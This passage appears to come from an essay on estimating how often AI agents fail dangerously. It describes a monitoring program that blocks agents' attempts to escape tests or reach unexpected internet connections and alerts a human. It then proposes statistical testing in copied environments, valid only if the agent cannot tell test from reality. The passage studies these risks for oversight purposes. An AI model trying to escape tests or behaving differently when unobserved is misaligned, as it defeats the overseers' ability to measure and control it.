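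Past incidents are also a poor guide to future rates because companies respond to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that monitors for attempts to escape a test or use an unexpected internet connection. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The past incidents occurred in runs without this guardrail.

A developer can learn more from an incident by building a safe copy of the environment and running the agent there many times. By the earlier calculation, 2,995 runs without an attack would support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate in that environment, provided the agent can't tell the copy from the original.
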